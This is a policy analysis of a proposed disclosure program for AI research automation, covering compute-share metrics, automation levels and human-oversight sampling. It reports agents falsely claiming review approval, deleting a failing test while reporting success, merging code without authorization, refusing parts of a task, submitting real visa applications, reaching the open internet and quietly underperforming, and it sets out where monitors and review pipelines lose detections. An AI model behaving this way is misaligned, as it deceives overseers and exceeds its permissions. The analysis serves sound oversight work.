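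Companies could publish more than the public summaries that ARI would require. Anthropic's voluntary publication *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already covers a wider range of subjects: how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates its computing.

For the other three categories, the public would depend on a government report that combines information from all the developers. ARI describes this report as annual in one place and "periodic" in another. With so few developers, combined figures can still reveal information about individual companies. Suppose the report gives an average autonomous share of 20% across five developers. A developer that knows its own share is 30% can work out that the other four average 17.5%. If three of those four have published their own figures, it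 can calculate the last one exactly. The government could publish ranges or general trends instead, but that would make it harder to judge how fast automation is growing.

### What Congress would decide and what it would leave to the regulator

ARI wants Congress to fix the outline of the program and the regulator to fill in the details through rulemaking, the process by which a federal agency writes binding rules, usually after inviting public comment. The division is clear for some provisions but not for others:

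| Provision | Who would decide |
|---|---|
| The four broad categories | Congress |
| Subcategories and rules of measurement | The regulator |
| Filing deadlines | The regulator, although ARI proposes four business days for material changes |
| Changes to the compute threshold | The regulator, on a fixed cycle |
| Changes to the $100 million threshold | ARI does not say |
| The meaning of "material" | ARI does not say |
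| Which agency receives the filings | ARI leaves this open |
| Whether the program continues after nine years | Congress |

Leaving measurement to an agency makes sense because AI research methods change faster than Congress usually legislates, and a technical definition written into law in 2027 could be useless by 2029. But the details left to the agency would largely determine how much the government learned. Under the blueprint, the agency could require weekly calculations and set a low bar for material changes, which would let the government follow a sudden shift almost as it happened, or it could choose quarterly calculations and a high bar, which would produce little beyond four reports a year.

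Writing the rules would also delay reporting. The nine years would begin when the law passed, so there could be at most 36 quarters of reports. If the agency took 18 months to write its rules, it would miss the first six quarters, which ARI needs as a baseline. Congress could shorten this gap by putting definitions in the law that the regulator could later replace, but it would first have to settle the three categories that ARI has not named.

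### An invented example: from 12% to 31%

Suppose a covered developer called Larkfield AI spends about a fifth of its research compute on a category called "experiments" (both names are invented). In the first quarter of 2027, autonomous work accounts for 12% of that category's compute. On Monday, May 10, Larkfield introduces an agent that can plan and run a batch of experiments overnight, and the share rises to 31% almost at once. Nobody notices until Thursday, May 27, when an analyst compiles the figures.

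The analyst can do this because Larkfield keeps a detailed log of its computing. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes such a log as a way to verify a slowdown in AI development. Each entry records a job's chip-hours and details such as the type of work, the user, the kind of chip and the model. For ARI's purposes, Larkfield would also have to record whether a person or an agent was in charge of each job, and give more weight to hours on faster chips, since a new chip can do several times as much computing in an hour as an old one.

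If the regulator considers the change material, events could go as follows:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Who knows about the change |
|---|---|---|
| May 10 | The share starts to rise | Possibly nobody |
| May 14 | The extra filing is due, if the clock starts with the change | Possibly nobody |
| May 27 | The analyst finds the change | Larkfield |
| June 3 | The extra filing is due, if the clock starts with discovery | Larkfield and the regulator |
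| After June 30 | Larkfield submits its quarterly filing, by a date that the regulator has set | Larkfield and the regulator |
| Later, perhaps in 2028 | The government publishes its combined report | The public, though probably without Larkfield's name |

The second deadline falls on June 3 because Memorial Day, on May 31, is not a business day. By then the new agent has been running experiments for more than three weeks.

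The extra filing gives the two shares, 12% and 31%, and lists any responses under Larkfield's safety framework. There may be none, because under ARI's standards a framework's thresholds refer to how a model behaves or scores on tests, not to the share of compute. Larkfield could more than double the autonomous share of its experiments without crossing a threshold, unless it had separately tested the new agent and found that its abilities were above the limit. Without such a finding, the regulator would know about the change, but the framework would not require Larkfield to respond.

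The quarterly filing might make the change look smaller. The share was 12% for the first 39 days of the quarter and 31% for the remaining 52, so if Larkfield uses about the same amount of computing each day, the quarter's average is roughly 23%. If the share doesn't change again, the next quarter's average will be 31%. A regulator that received only quarterly averages would see 12%, 23% and 31%, which looks like steady growth rather than a single jump. The extra filing would correct that impression, as would requiring companies to report weekly figures, or the figure for the last week of the quarter along with the average.

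Larkfield could also argue that it did not have to file the extra report. The category uses only a fifth of its research compute, so the change adds 3.8 percentage points to the autonomous share across the company. ARI does not say whether a change has to be material for one category or for the developer's research as a whole. If only the total counted, a company could automate an entire small category without filing an extra report.

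The definition of "autonomous work" could change the reported share even more. Suppose that 2 of the 31 percentage points come from running the agents and the other 29 from the experiments they launch. If the regulator counted only the computing used to run the agents, Larkfield would report 2%. Larkfield might also argue that none of the work was autonomous, because a researcher had requested each batch of experiments and read the results in the morning. ARI leaves both questions to the measurement rules, so Larkfield could report the same night's work as 31%, 2% or 0%.

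## How much AI research do AI systems do now, and can it be measured?

Anthropic estimates that its AI model, Claude, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of the measured work entirely by itself. Anthropic published these estimates on September 17 in a set of measurements that is probably the most detailed any AI company has released on the subject.

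Other figures for the same company are quite different. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude's share of the code at 80%. Anthropic has also reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they used to, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. All of these numbers could be right, because writing code, leading a task and speeding up progress are different things. ARI's blueprint relies mainly on another measure, the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work.

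### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown days before the post appeared (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The company presented its measurements as tools for such an effort and expects its own numbers to change if developers agree to slow down.

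Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations about as much access as its internal risk teams have. The evaluators would monitor the same measurements, but until they report, the 26% figure is Anthropic's own estimate.

According to a summary by Globaia, METR's study of Anthropic found that AI sped up research mainly by helping researchers. Working alone, AI was not yet producing major advances in the core work of training models, though researchers described "signs of life". This outside evidence fits Anthropic's report that nothing was fully autonomous, but it doesn't confirm the 26%.

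OpenAI's September announcement of its "automated research intern" instead describes what a system can do, not how much of OpenAI's research it does. OpenAI could have met the goal with a system that only a few of its staff used. The two announcements therefore don't show which company has automated more.

Accounts from outside the companies are scarce. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME on October 14, presented a new report as a rare look at how the companies are pursuing self-improving AI.

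### The six levels of automation

Anthropic's 26% figure is based on a scale that Epoch AI proposed in June. Economists study automation using O*NET, a US database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) explains that these tasks are far too broad to describe work at an AI laboratory, so Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than 60 tasks, in six categories that follow the research cycle. The category for running things includes watching training runs for problems and keeping large clusters of chips working.

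Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5. Anthropic's version calls the ratings automation levels, or AL0 to AL5:

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing useful | All of the work |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking something up | The work, much as before |
| AL2, assists | Noticeably speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the work and review everything |
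| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction | Make the decisions and put the parts together |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task | Little or nothing |

The boundaries between levels are less clear in practice. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to test a new mix of training data. The agent writes the scripts, launches the runs, repairs one that fails and returns a table of results. This work looks like AL4. But if she changed the request twice along the way and chose which runs to repeat, a grader could reasonably call it AL3, and it would no longer count toward the 26%.

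IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, describes how Anthropic assigned its work to levels. The company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and organized them into a tree with 542 nodes, of which 378 were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude grader chose the level.

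A separate grader can catch a careless first judgment, but not an error that it would make too. If Claude tends to overrate its own contribution, a second Claude may well do the same. People would also find these ratings difficult. Epoch AI concedes that its own ratings are "quite subjective" and that others could develop better methods, such as internal benchmarks.

The result also depends on how a company divides up its work. If AI leads two of ten kinds of task, its share is 20%. If the company then splits one of those two into five narrower kinds, AI leads six of fourteen, or 43%, though the work hasn't changed. Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times, and it uses finer divisions for work that depends on research "taste". These choices are sensible for forecasting, but different ones would produce a different percentage. Weighting the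 tasks by hours or importance would reduce the problem, but someone would have to choose the weights.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months also doesn't show how much more of the work AI took over, because it tracks only the share of tasks above a threshold. Suppose AI "leads" a task when it does at least 75% of the work. If its part in 25 out of 100 equal tasks grows from 60% to 80%, the AI-led share rises from zero to 25%, but AI has taken over only another 5% of all the work. Anthropic's rise may reflect a much larger change. Publishing the full distribution across levels every month would help show how large it is.

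Any list of tasks will also soon become incomplete. Epoch AI points out that AI systems may not need to do some things that human researchers do, such as writing memos for each other, and might make progress in ways that do not resemble human research at all. If so, a list based on human work would miss the most important part of what the systems do.

### Five candidate measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose more than a dozen metrics for the extent of automation and its effects on progress and oversight. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so companies and governments should combine several with different weaknesses. For confidential reports to governments, they favor four: how companies distribute their compute, the capital share of research spending, the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, and incidents in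 which AI systems subvert controls. ARI's main measure is close to the first of these.

The measures that ARI and the companies have discussed fall into five groups:

| Measure | What it captures | What an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | The resources that go to autonomous work | Computing logs that show who was in charge of each job |
| Share of tasks by level | How much of the work people have handed over | A random sample of tasks to grade again |
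| Researcher-equivalent hours | The human labor that AI replaced | A credible estimate of how long people would have taken |
| Speed-up | How much faster staff work, or models improve | Internal data from before and after |
| Performance on research tasks | What AI is able to do | Access to the model and a test it has not trained on |

To estimate the share of tasks, an auditor could draw 200 tasks at random and have independent experts grade them. If the true share were 26%, the sampling error would be about 6 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell 26% from 1%, but not from 30%. Disagreement among the experts would probably be a bigger problem.

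### Share of compute

Chips can be counted, and companies log the jobs that run on them. Wheatley quotes Anthropic's view that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Some totals are already public. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company's compute bill was $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and by the company's estimate less than a third went to serving customers.

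Even totals can be hard to reconcile. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If spending grows fourfold a year, a bill of $8.9 billion for the first half implies only about $7.4 billion for the third quarter. Either growth sped up or, more likely, the two figures count different costs. An auditor with access to the accounts could determine which.

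Deciding which jobs were autonomous is harder, as the Larkfield example showed. An auditor can confirm from a log that a job used 4,000 chip-hours, but not whether a person or an AI system was in charge of it. The total is therefore much easier to audit than the portion used by autonomous jobs, which is what ARI cares about.

A correct share can still mislead. In the invented laboratory below, people and agents run 100 experiments a month between them, and an experiment normally takes 100 chip-hours:

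| Situation | Experiments run by agents | Compute for autonomous work (chip-hours) | Total compute (chip-hours) | Autonomous share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 of 100 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 20% |
| Agents' experiments become four times as large | 20 of 100 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 50% |
| Agents take over 40 more experiments, and people start a large training run | 60 of 100 | 6,000 | 50,000 | 12% |

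In the second row the share more than doubles, although agents do the same 20 experiments under the same supervision. In the third row agents do three times as many experiments as at the start, but their share falls because the training run uses 40,000 chip-hours. If the laboratory had let an agent plan and manage that run, the share would have been 92%. A single job, and a judgment about who was in charge of it, can therefore affect the share more than all the other work that month.

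The effect would be strongest for short periods. IT之家 notes that Anthropic's published compute breakdown covers one week, July 13 to 20. A large run that started a few days later could have changed the breakdown considerably.

Better agents can also lower the share. If the agents at the starting point needed half the computing to get the same answers, they would use 1,000 of 9,000 chip-hours, or 11%. Wasteful agents would raise the share. Some research uses very little computing. Anthropic warns that compute share does not directly represent its overall effort on safety, because safety research often needs far less computing than frontier training does. Reading results, planning and choosing what to study next also need little computing, so an agent could take over all three and barely change the share.

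A company could lower the share it reports by having a person approve each batch of experiments with a quick click. It could also raise the share to impress investors by letting agents run large, pointless jobs, though this would be expensive.

### Researcher-equivalent hours

This measure is meant to capture the human labor that AI replaces, which compute share misses. But people would often not have done the same work. Suppose agents run 200 experiments overnight, each of which would have taken a researcher five hours to set up. The company could report 1,000 hours, but without agents it might have run only the ten most promising experiments, which would have taken 50 hours. One participant in a comment thread on the Redwood Research blog raised this objection to measuring the fraction of work that AI does, arguing that AI changes what work a company does. The objection also applies to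 the share of tasks, and at least as strongly to hours.

An outsider can check that the agents ran 200 experiments but not what would have happened without them. The best available test is a randomized trial, in which some researchers do a task with AI and others without it. Chan and colleagues include such trials among their metrics and warn that they take much more effort than surveys or capability tests. A company could run a few each year to calibrate its estimates, but running them for every kind of task every quarter would be impractical, so ARI reasonably treats these hours as a supplement.

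### Speed-up

"Speed-up" can mean how much faster researchers work or how much faster the models improve. The second is usually smaller, because research needs chips as well as labor, and working faster doesn't give researchers more chips.

A July note by METR (2026) on researchers at Anthropic considers why eight times as much code need not mean eight times as much research value. One possibility is that researchers write some of the extra code because coding with AI is fun. The note's guess is that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to a claim about Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, guesses that the required speedup is 5 times and interprets a model from the AI Futures Project as implying about 8. Anthropic had estimated that doubling progress would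 take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research takes this to mean about 40 times, which it finds very hard to believe.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Let s be the speed-up of researchers, hold compute fixed, and assume that progress speeds up by

P = s^a

where a, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly progress depends on labor. If progress doubles when researchers are D times as fast, then a = ln 2 / ln D. For researchers who are four times as fast, the four estimates imply:

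| Source of the estimate | Researcher speed-up that doubles progress | Progress when researchers are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| METR's note | 3.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Redwood Research | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| AI Futures Project's model | 8 times | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic, as Redwood Research reads it | 40 times | 1.3 times |

The sources do not all define researcher speed-up the same way, and they may not use this formula. Still, a regulator that received only the productivity figure could not tell whether progress had more than doubled or risen by less than a third.

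Measuring progress directly seems better, as METR did using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny reports that, by this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Even so, the team would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The index cannot show what caused the acceleration, and METR's estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it is a judgment based on other evidence.

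Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up of its research below 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, and although the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, it also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. Readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was so close to 2.

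Outsiders can check how much AI speeds up research, though METR's study took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. Repeating it every quarter at five companies would occupy about eleven people full time. That is not many for a federal agency, provided it could hire people with the right skills.

OpenAI and Anthropic have recently begun to share another measure of progress, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A lower loss is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in November, and Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

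An examiner with access to a model could recalculate its loss on a fixed set of texts. But loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A laboratory whose agents greatly improved that stage would show no improvement on this measure. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as the basis for a limit.

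### Performance on research tasks

Tests of research ability can give the earliest warning, because a model may be able to do a job before a company assigns it. In an April 2026 test described by The Next Web, nine Claude agents worked on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. They closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

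The agents had roughly ten times as many working hours as the two people. But nine agents working nonstop can complete 800 hours of work in less than four days, so they took less calendar time. The agents could also tell clearly from a numerical score whether an idea had worked, whereas many research decisions have no such signal.

Another Anthropic experiment came closer to testing those decisions. It examined difficult moments in real research sessions, when a person had to choose the next step. Claude's result rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The Next Web describes the experiment as a test of whether Claude could pick a better step than the researcher did, but then describes the result as how often Claude matched the researcher's judgment. Matching the researcher's choices would not show that Claude can improve on them.

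These tests measure what models can do, which may be more than a company uses them for. Chan and colleagues add that existing benchmarks mostly cover software engineering and largely neglect how researchers generate and prioritize ideas. They also say it is unclear how far good scores lead to higher productivity in real workplaces. Companies can also train their models, deliberately or not, on problems that resemble the test. An outsider could avoid this by using secret problems, but would still need access to unreleased models. METR researchers have also found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure.

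### Is ARI right to rely on compute share?

Compute share is a reasonable first measure. It comes from records that companies need anyway, and Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of compute relatively easy to track. ARI is also right that a regulator should not have to depend on a company's guess about what its staff would have done without AI.

The share is a weak main measure of automation, though. It can rise when nothing has changed in how people work, and fall while agents take over more of the research. This would be a bigger problem if ARI's extra filings depended on the share, because a large training run could trigger a filing or hide a change that should trigger one.

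The regulator could partly fix this by having companies report their largest training runs separately and say who proposed and managed each one. In the third row of the example, the share for ordinary experiments would then be 60%, the same as the agents' share of the experiments. In the second row it would still be 50%, because the agents' experiments had become larger. Counting experiments as well would give the correct 20%. Companies should also report total chip-hours, because if the supply quadruples in a year, a constant 12% share means four times as much autonomous research.

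These corrections would not reveal that agents had taken over planning or the choice of research questions, because that work uses little compute. The regulator would need something like the AL0 to AL5 scale to detect this, with a fixed list of tasks, a published rule for weighting them, and examiners who grade a sample themselves. The ratings would remain partly subjective. But if they rose sharply while the compute share stayed flat, or the reverse, examiners would know where to investigate. A company would also have to manipulate two quite different sets of records to hide the change.

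Under ARI's blueprint, the regulator could require all of this. But it would have to choose the task list before the first filings, because a company that kept no record in 2027 of who chose its experiments could hardly reconstruct one in 2029.

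## How could a report show whether humans still oversee the work?

A quarterly filing could show how many of the AI systems' outputs people examined and how often they stopped or changed something. It is much harder to report whether those people understood what they examined. ARI wants to know both, so its blueprint pairs review-sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs a person examined, with a fixed test of "meaningful" oversight.

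Americans for Responsible Innovation lists four conditions in this test and allows for others. It does not specify whether a company would pass or fail each condition or just describe how far the company meets it.

### Can people step in, and do they?

The first condition is that people can and do intervene in an AI system's outputs or actions before these feed into other research work. Whether people can intervene depends mostly on the software. For example, if an agent's code cannot enter the shared codebase until a person approves it, an examiner can confirm this from the permission settings. To show whether people do intervene, the company could report how many outputs were held for human review and how many of those the reviewers rejected or changed.

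These counts are ambiguous. If people reject only 1% of the agents' work, the agents may be very good or the reviewers may be approving everything without reading it. A post on a forum of CFA UK, a British association of investment professionals, summarizes Anthropic's data on users of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so their oversight looks weaker on one measure and stronger on the other. On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. ARI does not say whether these pauses would count as human intervention.

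The record of approvals should come from the software that controls the codebase, because an agent's own account may be false. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In a small fraction of them, agents added code to the main codebase without authorization or falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

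The regulator would also have to decide what counts as stepping in "before". In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any moment, and 吕 reports that they delegate tasks to each other and correct each other's mistakes through a shared messaging system. One agent might act on another's result within seconds, before a person could look at it. If only the final result of a project counts, people may often step in beforehand.

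### Is there time to check?

ARI's second condition is that the volume and speed of outputs still let a supervisor properly assess or verify "each distinct automated R&D action". A company could easily report the number of outputs per reviewer and the time spent on each. But if every step an agent takes is an action, no large developer could meet the condition. Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, according to 吕. Checking a billion decisions at one minute each would take 16.7 million hours, or about 104,000 people working full time for a month. The regulator would learn very little if every company failed by that much every quarter.

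The condition becomes usable if the regulator counts a larger unit, such as a finished experiment, as one action. If an average experiment takes an agent 5,000 steps, a billion steps make up 200,000 experiments. At half an hour each, about 625 people could check them all in a month. That would be expensive but conceivable, and a company could report how close it came. But someone who checks a finished experiment may miss a bad decision halfway through it.

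Companies already have trouble reviewing code as fast as AI writes it. The Next Web reported in June that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

### Do supervisors know enough?

The hardest condition to report as a fact is that supervisors have enough information and resources to verify the system's safety. A company could list the resources its supervisors have, such as the agents' full transcripts (records of everything an agent did and wrote), time, tools and relevant expertise. But the list would not show that these were enough.

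It would still be worth asking for, because some reviewers may see only an agent's own summary. In one of Zhang's examples, an agent updating a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of the sessions. A person who read only the summary in such a case could approve the work, and the company could truthfully report that a human had examined it.

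Transcripts may also become less informative. Monitors often rely on the text in which an agent reasons about what to do next. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests of models indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the paper behind that post, add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated. A company's reviewers could therefore have the same access every quarter but learn less from it each time.

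The condition, taken literally, is also impossible to meet because, as the institute notes, developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always behave as intended. The regulator could ask a narrower question, such as whether reviewers were able to reproduce a sample of the agents' results.

### Do the rules keep people in control?

The last condition requires a company's review rules to ensure "material human control over autonomous decision making". The company could file these rules with a list of the decisions that need a named person's approval, such as starting a large training run or changing the monitoring software. It could also report how often staff made exceptions.

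People can lose control without anyone breaking a rule. An article on the brokerage site Webull describes a case from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which Claude agents refused to do parts of a task and nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. People were formally in control because they had assigned the task, but the agents had decided which parts of it to do. A company could report how long it took a person to discover such cases, though that figure would leave out any that nobody discovered.

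### What a sampling rate can show

The share of agents' actions that people review is easier to audit than any of the four conditions, as long as the company logs each review. If agents take a billion actions a month, roughly Anthropic's scale, and people review 0.1% of them, that makes a million reviews. At one minute each, which is too short to judge anything complicated, the reviews would take about 16,700 hours, or about 104 full-time staff working 160 hours a month.

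A much smaller sample can be useful if the company draws it at random. If a fraction p of all outputs are faulty, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs include no faults is

(1 − p)^n

For p = 1/1,000 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. So if reviewers check 3,000 random outputs and find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that the true fault rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Among a billion actions, that could still mean up to a million faults a month. For other sample sizes, the limit is roughly 3/n:

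| Random outputs reviewed, with no faults found | Share of a billion | Time at one minute each | Highest likely fault rate | Faults a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.0003% | 50 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1,670 hours | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 16,700 hours | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |

The highest likely fault rate depends on the number of outputs reviewed, not just the share. A small laboratory with a million outputs a month could also review 0.1% of them, or 1,000. If it found no faults, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, a thousand times the upper limit for the larger company. A filing should therefore give both the number and the share of outputs reviewed. It should also give the number of faults found, which ARI's example of a sampling rate leaves out.

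Random samples are also likely to miss rare but serious events. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. If each incident had left a single transcript, a random 0.1% sample would have had about a 0.4% chance of including any. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, people would have had to read more than half of the transcripts. This is a good reason to have software search for suspicious cases first.

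### Anthropic's monitoring figures

Anthropic relies heavily on such software, and its September post includes figures on how it monitors its agents. 吕 gives most of them, and 박정환 (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for a Korean programmers' forum, gives the coverage rate:

| Stage | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|
| Decisions by agents | More than 1 billion in August |
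| Share that software checks before the agent acts | 100% |
| Share that the software blocks | About 0.002%, or roughly 20,000 in August |
| Conversations that software flags afterward | About 100,000 a week |
| Conversations that go to people for review | About 50 a week |

The 100% figure covers only checks by software. After a classifier removes false alarms and a first review sorts the rest, people see about 1 in 2,000 of the flagged conversations. If each took an hour, one person could review them all in little more than a working week.

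These figures don't give the sampling rate ARI wants, because Anthropic counts decisions in one place and conversations in another. Fifty conversations a week is about 220 in August. If the average conversation contained 1,000 decisions, people reviewed about 0.02% of all decisions this way, or 0.002% if it contained 100. The count also leaves out ordinary supervision. Claude did none of the measured work entirely by itself, so staff presumably check much of it as part of their jobs. A regulator would need to count both kinds of review and report them separately.

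The number of blocked actions is also hard to interpret. It could rise because agents were behaving worse, because the company had made its monitor stricter, or because the agents were doing more work. A total doesn't show what kinds of behavior were involved, either. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes behavior ranging from using a link shortener to get around a tool's limits to exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server.

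The number of real problems that the monitoring misses matters more. To judge this, 박정환 writes, outsiders would need the share of known kinds of misbehavior that the monitors detect, and tests by independent experts who try to get past them. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, explains in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that Anthropic and OpenAI test their own monitors by writing artificial transcripts of harmful behavior and checking whether the monitors flag them. But GovAI found that Anthropic reported only how often the monitors flagged these transcripts, not how many then passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer.

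A company could truthfully report a detection rate of 90% even if only about half of the harmful transcripts reached a person. This would happen if the first monitor flagged 90% of harmful transcripts, the classifier kept 80% of those, and the first review forwarded 70% of what remained.

### What the rate leaves out

A company can also choose which outputs people review. Suppose its agents produce 10,000 outputs in a week, of which 9,900 are routine checks of log files and 100 are changes to the code that trains the next model. If people review 100 outputs, the sampling rate is 1%, whether they read every change to the training code or none. A random sample would include only one such change on average. Separate rates for each kind of work would show which kinds people reviewed, as long as the regulator defined the kinds in advance.

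Automated screening makes the results harder to interpret. If reviewers find real problems in 20 of the 50 conversations they receive, that 40% rate applies only to conversations the software flagged as most urgent. To estimate how many problems the software missed, the company would also have to give reviewers a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Even 3,000 of these a year would be enough to detect a common failure, though not a rare one.

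The sampling rate also does not measure how well reviewers spot faults. The calculation for 3,000 clean outputs assumes that a reviewer notices every fault. If reviewers notice only one in five, the highest likely fault rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, or up to five million faults in a billion actions. ARI would require public summaries only for the category that includes oversight, so members of the public might also see a high sampling rate and reasonably assume that the reviews were careful.

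A company could roughly measure its reviewers' skill by mixing 100 outputs with known faults into their normal work and reporting how many they caught. If they caught 80, their true detection rate would probably be between about 70% and 90%. Some of the faults could copy Zhang's example of a deleted test and a cheerful summary. The company could also run the same outputs through its automated filters first, which would fill the gap that GovAI found. ARI's blueprint does not mention such tests, but the regulator could require them under its power to write measurement rules.

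Planted faults work best when they are visible in the output. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it. A reviewer who sees one weak result cannot easily tell whether the agent withheld effort or the problem was hard. To find out, the company would have to compare the agent's performance across many similar tasks, which it could do without raising its sampling rate.

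## Could the government rely on what companies report?

The government could rely on the figures it could check. A developer's own employees would compile every number in a quarterly disclosure from the company's logs, and the company might have a reason to misreport them. Americans for Responsible Innovation tries to address this by borrowing from US securities law, which has required companies to report on themselves since the 1930s, and by adding safeguards such as examinations and whistleblower protection.

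Federal officials already depend on AI companies to report their own mishaps. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. Officials might have found those applications anyway, because they reached a government website, but nobody outside a company can see whether agents have taken over its experiments. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

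### Forms 10-Q and 8-K

A company with publicly traded shares in the United States files Form 10-Q with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) after each of the first three quarters of its financial year. The form contains financial statements, management's discussion of the results, and any important changes in the company's risks. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must each certify that, to their knowledge, the form contains no untrue statement of a material fact. After the fourth quarter, the company files a longer annual report, Form 10-K.

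Form 8-K is for events that investors should hear about sooner, such as a bankruptcy, a change of auditor or the departure of a chief executive. The company usually has four business days to file it.

In July 2023 the SEC added serious cyberattacks to those events. A company must describe the nature, scope and timing of any material cyber incident, and its likely effect on the business. The four business days start when the company decides the incident is material, which may be well after it discovers the attack. To discourage stalling, the rule requires the company to make that decision "without unreasonable delay". The US attorney general can postpone publication if it would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

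ARI's quarterly disclosure corresponds to the SEC's Form 10-Q, and its material-change filing to Form 8-K, which has the same four-business-day deadline. But the blueprint lacks the SEC's rule against unreasonable delay. Copying the SEC's wording would help, but requiring companies to calculate the figures every week would be easier to enforce, because nobody would have to argue about what was reasonable.

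ARI also copies only the quarterly report, leaving out any counterpart to the annual one, Form 10-K. This is a significant gap, because outside auditors fully audit the accounts in the annual report but give the quarterly ones only a lighter review. ARI could add an annual filing and have an auditor check the year's compute shares against the logs.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Securities filings are public, so investors, journalists and rival companies can compare them with other information, and investors who lose money because of a false statement can sue. Bloomberg Government's *SEC's 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) links the rapid growth of AI disclosures in annual reports to the prospect of such lawsuits. Under ARI's program, only the government and any verifiers it hired would read a developer's filings, and ARI does not propose letting anyone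 else sue over a false one.

Public companies also face trouble for exaggerating. The SEC has no AI-specific disclosure rules, but it is concerned about "AI washing", in which companies overstate what their AI can do or how they use it, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). A developer could tell investors that agents run most of its research and tell the regulator that they run very little, but that would be risky if the regulator compared the two filings. The regulator could therefore use a listed developer's public filings to check its confidential ones.

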